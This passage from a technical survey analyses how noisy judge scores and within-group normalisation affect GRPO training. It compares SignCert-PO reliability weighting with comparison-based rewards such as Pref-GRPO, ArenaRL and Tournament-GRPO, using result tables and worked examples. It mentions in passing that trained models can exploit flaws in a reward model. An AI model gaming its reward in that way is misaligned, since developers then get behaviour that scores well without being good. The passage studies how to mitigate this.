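Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid estimating τ altogether. They ask how much the reward model's parameters would have to change before an advantage changed sign. Many reward models turn a response into a list of numbers, its features h_i, and compute the score as a weighted sum of them. Changing only these final weights, the smallest change that can flip the sign of a mean-only advantage is

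Δ_i = |r_i − mean| / (distance between h_i and the group's average features)

The SignCert-PO method multiplies the mean-only advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_i. The result is the least favourable advantage that any change of size ε could produce.

The formula for Δ_i is exact for mean-only advantages. For normalised advantages, Ono and colleagues give an approximation, because changing the weights also changes σ. The approximation is unnecessary for the sign, because dividing by σ never changes it. It is needed only for the least favourable size of a normalised advantage, which has no simple exact formula.

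Δ_i partly distinguishes small real differences from noise. When two responses are nearly identical, Δ_i can be large even though their scores are close, because their features are close too. It is small when the responses have very different features but almost the same score. In practice, feature distances varied little, so the size of the advantage determined most of the weighting.

Developers choose ε so that a set share of the responses in each batch have a Δ_i below it. Those responses get a negative multiplier, which reverses their advantages. Suppose the two constructed groups form a batch, all eight responses have the same feature distance, and ε is set so that 40% of responses fall below it. The near-tie group's advantages change from +0.035, −0.025, +0.015 and −0.025 to +0.002, +0.008, −0.018 and +0.008. Its share of the total squared advantage falls from 1.7% to 0.4%. The reversals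 help in this example because the noise had put most pairs in the wrong order. With purely random noise, the original sign is right slightly more often than not, so a reversal does harm on average.

To measure the effect, Ono and colleagues treated the judgments of a larger model as the truth and trained a smaller reward model to imitate them. The table shows how often the larger model preferred the trained model's output to a reference answer, in percent:

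| Task and model | Before training | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 50.8 |

The baseline already leaves out the division, so these gains don't come from removing it. Much of the largest gain comes from preventing a late decline. Dr. GRPO reached 55.8% on the first task before falling to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1%. Weighting by the size of the advantage, without the features, gave 54.3%.

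A poor choice of ε does the same kind of harm as a wrong τ. On the first task, success ranged from 20% with 10% of responses reversed to 60% with 40% reversed. When Ono and colleagues trained the reward model on 20 times as much preference data, SignCert-PO did worse than Dr. GRPO at every setting they tried, although each result comes from a single run.

SignCert-PO handles uneven reliability within a group, because each response has its own Δ_i. It can also reduce the influence of a whole group whose advantages are all fragile. But ε is relative to the batch, so if every group is unreliable, many responses still pass.

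Weighting by reliability protects against bias only when the favoured responses have unusual features. In a small simulation with eight possible responses, the two that exploited the reward model had the highest scores but small values of Δ_i. But a false preference that barely depends on the reward model's exact parameters gives a large Δ_i and keeps nearly its full effect. Using several reward models has the same weakness if they share a false preference. In the first summary task, a method that penalised disagreement among three reward models reached only 6.1%.

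## Replacing scores with comparisons

Weighting by reliability reduces the influence of uncertain scores but mostly leaves the responses in the same order. Several research teams have tried to improve the order by having the judge compare responses instead of scoring each one. GRPO still needs one reward per response, so these methods turn the comparisons into numbers. Most then divide by the group's standard deviation as before.

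### Whether judges compare better than they score

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang and colleagues argue that when two images are close in quality, deciding which is better is usually more reliable than giving each a well-calibrated score. Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument for agents in *ArenaRL*.

This could be true because a judge may apply a stricter standard in one call than in another. If both responses are in the same call, the judge applies one standard to both, and that part of the error cancels. Suppose τ = 0.05 and these differences in standard account for half of the noise variance. Comparing two responses in one call then lowers the error rate from 24% to 16% when the true gap is 0.05, but only from 44% to 42% when it is 0.01.

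Comparison also introduces position bias, where the judge prefers a response because of its place in the prompt. This bias matters most in near-ties, where a small bonus for coming first can outweigh the difference in quality. The ArenaRL judge therefore assesses each pair in both orders and adds up the scores, so a fixed bonus for the first position cancels out. For Pref-GRPO, Wang and colleagues count 28 judge requests for a group of eight, one for each pair, so it appears to judge each pair in only one order.

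There is little direct evidence that comparisons order close responses better than separate scores do. Wang and colleagues assert it without measuring it. Zhang and colleagues report that AI judges agreed with people in 73.9% of benchmark evaluations, but those evaluations compared a trained agent with a fixed baseline, not two close responses from one agent. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which comparisons and separate scores differed substantially in reliability, but such a difference could favour either method. In *QUEST*, showing the judge a second report stopped scores from bunching at the maximum, which lets them differ more, but their order could still be wrong.

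Most of the evidence therefore comes from models trained with comparisons, where other things usually changed too.

### Win rates in Pref-GRPO

Pref-GRPO has a judge compare every pair of images in a group. The reward for image i is its win rate:

w_i = (number of other images that image i beats) / (G − 1)

The method then normalises the win rates within the group.

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1 Dev on 5,000 prompts with eight images each. The judge was UnifiedReward-Think, a model that compares images. They tested the results on UniGenBench, their own benchmark of 600 prompts, in which Gemini-2.5-Pro checks whether each image meets specific requirements, and on two benchmarks from other researchers:

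| Reward in training | UniGenBench | GenEval | T2I-CompBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 48.17 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 46.77 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 50.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | not given |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward-Think | 69.46 | 70.53 | 51.85 |
| The same, with 10% of verdicts reversed | 67.92 | 70.12 | 51.03 |

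Pref-GRPO beat training on UnifiedReward scores by 5.84 points on UniGenBench. The largest gains were in rendering text (12.69 points) and logical reasoning (12.04). The gains on the other two benchmarks were 3.25 and 1.65 points.

For the run in the fourth row, Wang and colleagues kept the UnifiedReward scores but converted them to win rates by checking which image in each pair had scored higher. This accounts for only 0.70 of the 5.84-point gain. The other 5.14 points came with the switch to UnifiedReward-Think, which changed both the model and the method of judging. Having UnifiedReward-Think score images one at a time would show how much of the gain depends on comparing them.

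Wang and colleagues report that turning scores into win rates greatly reduced the drift towards dark images, and they call relative comparison the key stabilising factor. But this conversion changes only the spacing between scores. It keeps the images in the same order, including every ranking error. Eight distinct scores always become win rates of 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, so the top image gets an advantage of +1.53. Normalising the scores directly can give an image far ahead of the other seven an advantage of up to +2.65. Weaker updates from such outliers may explain why the drift slowed.

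Reversing 10% of the verdicts at random lowered the UniGenBench score by 1.54 points. This suggests that the method tolerates occasional errors, but it doesn't test how the method handles near-ties. The reversals were equally likely for clear and close pairs, so on average they moved all win rates towards one half and preserved the order. A real judge errs mostly on close pairs. If two images are equally good and the verdict is already random, reversing it makes no difference.

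Comparing every pair took 7 seconds per training step for groups of eight, while separate scoring took 3 seconds. For groups of 16, it took 22 seconds instead of 5, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size.

### Tournaments in ArenaRL

ArenaRL needs fewer comparisons because it ranks agent trajectories with a knockout tournament. The agent first produces one trajectory, the anchor, by always choosing the most probable next token. It samples the other N − 1 trajectories at random. The judge compares each of these with the anchor, and the resulting scores determine the seeding.

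In the knockout stage, the highest seed meets the lowest, and the loser of each match is out. A trajectory's final rank depends on how far it gets, with average scores from its matches separating those that lose in the same round. The best trajectory has rank 0, and the reward is

r_i = 1 − rank_i / (N − 1)

The rewards are therefore evenly spaced from 1 down to 0. ArenaRL then normalises them within the group.

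Zhang and colleagues compared five formats in groups of eight. They trained an agent with each one and measured how often two AI judges preferred its travel plans to a baseline on Open-Travel, their own benchmark:

| Format | Comparisons per group | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0 | 16.4% |
| Comparison with the anchor only | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (opponents with equal records meet) | 12 | 28.3% |
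| Double elimination, random seeding | 14 | 30.2% |
| Single elimination, seeded by the anchor | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

Seeded single elimination did almost as well as comparing all pairs, with half as many comparisons. However, the benchmark has only 250 queries, so a win rate of 32.5% has a standard error of about three percentage points, and the differences between formats are too small to rank them reliably. The win rates also measure how well the trained agents performed, not how accurately each format ordered the trajectories.

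In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used groups of 16 for travel planning and writing, and groups of eight for research reports:

| Training | Open-Travel | Research reports | Valid research reports | Writing (average score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% | 72.2 |
| GRPO with separate scores | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% | 73.6 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% | 80.3 |

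The win rates for research reports cover only valid reports, so GRPO's 25.2% comes from about 17 of the 100 test cases. One of the two evaluation judges, Qwen3-Max, was also the judge in training, which may favour ArenaRL on the two agent benchmarks.

The comparison with GRPO has a more serious confound, because ArenaRL's judge received the whole trajectory, including the reasoning and tool calls, while the GRPO judge received only the final answer. The 25.4-point gain on Open-Travel could come from comparing trajectories, ranking them or giving the judge more information.

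A later paper with several of the same researchers helps to separate these explanations. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaFlow*, list results for several methods on Open-Travel with the same underlying model and the same judge:

| Method | What the judge assesses | Open-Travel |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Each final answer separately | 16.4% |
| REINFORCE++ | Each final answer separately | 16.8% |
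| Writing-Zero | Each final answer against a random reference | 25.8% |
| Pref-GRPO | All pairs of final answers | 32.2% |
| ArenaRL | Selected pairs of whole trajectories | 35.9% |

Comparing final answers nearly doubled GRPO's win rate, even though the judge did not see the rest of the trajectory. This is the best evidence so far for replacing scores with comparisons. The ArenaRL figure is lower than 41.8%, perhaps because the agent in this experiment did not get the supervised training that the others received first.

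REINFORCE++, which uses batch-level scaling, did no better than GRPO on this benchmark. If the scores in nearly every group were mostly noise, reweighting the groups could not help much. The inaccurate ranking of responses may therefore have been a bigger problem here than dividing by each group's standard deviation.

### The effect of more judging

Pref-GRPO also used more judgments. For eight groups of 16, *ArenaFlow* puts the number of judge calls at 960 for Pref-GRPO, 240 for ArenaRL and 128 for GRPO. Some of the improvement could come from averaging over more judgments, even if a single comparison is no more accurate than a pair of scores.

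We can estimate the size of this effect for near-ties. Suppose each verdict depends on two new, independent scores with noise τ, and the response with the higher score wins. For a small true gap d, the better response wins with probability of about

1/2 + d / (2τ√π)

Averaging over all opponents preserves this small advantage but reduces the random variation. The ratio of true variance to noise variance in the win rates is then G/π times the ratio for single scores, or about 2.5 times for groups of eight and 5.1 times for groups of 16.

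Developers could use the same number of calls to score each response several times. Averaging those scores would raise the SNR by a factor of (G − 1)/2, which is 3.5 for groups of eight and 7.5 for groups of 16. Comparisons gain less because each verdict records only which response won. To match repeated scoring, a comparison would need a lower noise variance than the difference between two separate scores, by about 27% for groups of eight and 32% for groups of 16. Comparisons also require the judge to read two responses per call.

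A fair test of Pref-GRPO would therefore give GRPO the average of seven or eight scores per response. The near-tie group from earlier, with an SNR of 0.05, would still be a problem for either method, because even if its SNR rose by a factor of 2.5, noise would still make up almost nine tenths of a full-sized update.

### Repeated tournaments and joint scoring

Tournament-GRPO repeats the tournament several times. Each time, the program shuffles the responses and divides them into heats of two or four. In each heat, the judge must choose a fixed number of winners, which each receive a point and advance. The program adds up each response's points from all the tournaments, rescales the totals to run from 0 to 1, adds a reward for correct formatting, and normalises the result as in GRPO.

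Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports, with eight responses per prompt. They tried ten tournament settings and several kinds of separate scoring. The untrained model scored 32.1 on Deep Research Bench, a benchmark of long research tasks. The trained models scored:

| Reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score, GRPO | 38.6 | 32.1 |
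| One overall score, Dr. GRPO | 36.0 | 37.4 |
| Scores by criterion, GRPO | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Scores by criterion, Dr. GRPO | 37.0 | 37.5 |
| Scores by criterion, GDPO | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rates over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournaments, average of ten settings | 47.1 | 51.8 |
| Tournaments, best setting | 52.3 | 55.1 |

The best tournament setting beat win rates over all pairs by 4.5 points after two epochs, but picking the best of ten results exaggerates the benefit. The settings led by only 1.2 points on average. GDPO did as well as comparing all pairs, even though its judge scored each response separately.

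More repetitions should make the order more accurate if they average out noise, but the results did not improve steadily. With heats of two, the final score was 50.2 with one repetition, 53.0 with two, 47.8 with three, 55.0 with four and 53.8 with eight. The three-repetition setting had the best score after one epoch but was among the worst after two epochs. Each setting had a single training run, so much of this could be variation between runs. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was the judge in both training and evaluation, so part of the gain may reflect that judge's preferences.

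Joint scoring needs only one judge call per group. *AffectOmni* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train a model that answers questions about people's emotions and intentions in videos. The judge compares four responses and then scores each from 1 to 10. Unlike ranks, these scores can still show whether a gap is large or small. By default, the method computes advantages by subtracting the group mean, and dividing by the standard deviation is optional.

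The trained model answered 71.9% of questions correctly on IntentBench, compared with 69.2% for the strongest open-source competitor. This comparison does not isolate the effect of joint scoring, because the researchers also added rewards for attending to people and for describing events in order. They also instructed the judge to produce a differentiated ranking, which may lead it to distinguish between equally good responses.

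### Eight equal responses and a coin

Comparisons are meant to prevent normalisation from magnifying noise. To test whether they do, suppose eight responses are equally good and the judge decides each comparison by tossing a coin. The ideal update is zero because there is nothing to learn from the group.

Each response wins each of its seven comparisons with probability one half, so its win rate has a variance of 1/28 and a standard deviation of 0.19. The win rates cannot all be equal, because 28 wins do not divide evenly among eight responses. After normalisation, the squared advantages always add up to 8, as they would for a group with large differences. In one typical outcome, the responses win 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 comparisons, and the luckiest gets an advantage of +1.89.

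Evenly spaced ranks give the same result more rigidly. With eight responses, the advantages are always ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22, whether the gaps in quality are large or zero, because ranking discards the size of the gaps. Removing the division by the standard deviation would not help, since every group of ranks has the same standard deviation (0.33) and dividing by it only changes the overall scale.

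A single Tournament-GRPO tournament with heats of two also produces a fixed set of rewards. If every response has the correct format, the winner gets +2.02 even when every match is decided at random.

Comparisons therefore reduce the harm from near-ties only if they allow ties or order responses correctly more often than scores do. They do not reduce the weight of a group whose responses are ordered at random.

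### Why a larger spread is not a better signal

Wang and colleagues list the larger spread of win rates as an advantage of Pref-GRPO, because it keeps the divisor from being very small. They also point out that images collapsed sooner in training with HPSv2 than with UnifiedReward, whose scores had a larger spread. But the two reward models also have different biases, which could explain the timing.

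Win rates have a large spread even when they contain no information. If coin tosses decide every comparison among eight images, the win rates have a standard deviation of 0.19, far above the 0.026 of the scores in the near-tie group of four. A judge with extreme position bias produces an even larger spread. If it always picks the first image shown, and the program always presents the images in the same order, one image wins all seven of its comparisons, the next wins six, and so on down to the last, which wins none. The standard deviation is then 0.33, the highest possible for eight images, although the verdicts have nothing to do with quality.

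In the constructed near-tie group, the scores of 0.85, 0.79, 0.83 and 0.79 become win rates of 1, 0, 2/3 and 0 if neither response wins a tie. In the constructed spread group, the scores of 0.25, 0.38, 0.61 and 0.76 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

| | Near-tie group | Spread group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of scores | 0.026 | 0.198 |
| Standard deviation of win rates | 0.433 | 0.373 |
| Normalised advantage of the worst response, from scores | +1.35 | −1.26 |
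| Normalised advantage of the worst response, from win rates | +1.35 | −1.34 |

The near-tie group now has the larger spread, but its normalised advantages are unchanged because these win rates happen to be a shifted and rescaled version of the scores. Leaving out the division would no longer limit this group's influence either. With mean-only advantages, its share of the total squared advantage across groups rises from 1.7% with scores to 57% with win rates.

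Win rates in a group without ties always average one half, so the average training reward stays the same whether the responses improve or get worse. Yang and colleagues therefore use separate evaluations to measure progress. Gao and colleagues show that GRPO still trains on a reward whose average is constant, because each response can gain at the expense of the others.

### Ties, repeated comparisons and margins

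Some changes to the comparisons would let a group of equal responses count for less, but most of them also require leaving out the division. The table shows the average total squared advantage of the coin-toss group as a percentage of the total for a group of eight that the judge always orders correctly:

| Reward | With the division | Without the division |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced ranks | 100% | 100% |
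| Win rate, one comparison per pair | 100% | 33% |
| Win rate, ten comparisons per pair | 100% | 3.3% |
| Win rate, judge declares 90% of equal pairs tied | about 95% | 3.3% |

If the judge can declare ties, each response in a tied pair gets half a win. When every pair ties, all win rates are one half and the group contributes nothing to the update. But a single decisive verdict makes the win rates differ, and normalisation scales that difference up to full size. If the judge recognises 90% of equal pairs as ties, the chance that all 28 pairs in a group of eight equal responses tie is only 5%. Even at 99%, the group would get a full-sized update about a quarter of the time.

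Developers could also declare a tie whenever swapping the order of two responses changes the winner. If a judge always picks the response in the first position, every comparison would become a tie. If it picks at random each time, the two verdicts would still agree in half of the pairs, so many false wins would remain.

Repeating a comparison ranks two responses more accurately when one is really better. With a gap of 0.01, τ = 0.05 and independent errors, the better response wins a single comparison 56% of the time and the majority of 25 comparisons 71% of the time. When a judge always gives the same verdict on the same text, repetition doesn't help unless the prompt's wording or the order of the responses changes. For equally good responses, repetition brings the win rates closer to one half, but dividing by the group's standard deviation restores their spread.

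Weighting by margin keeps the size of each difference. The ArenaRL judge already scores both trajectories in every comparison, so the method could use the average difference between a trajectory's score and its opponents' scores. If each response had the same score in every comparison, this average margin would be

G/(G − 1) × (r_i − mean)

which is the mean-only advantage multiplied by a constant. Margins therefore keep near-ties from gaining weight, as long as the method leaves out the division. Joint scoring with mean-only advantages has the same benefit as margins with fewer calls, provided the judge is free to give equal responses equal scores.
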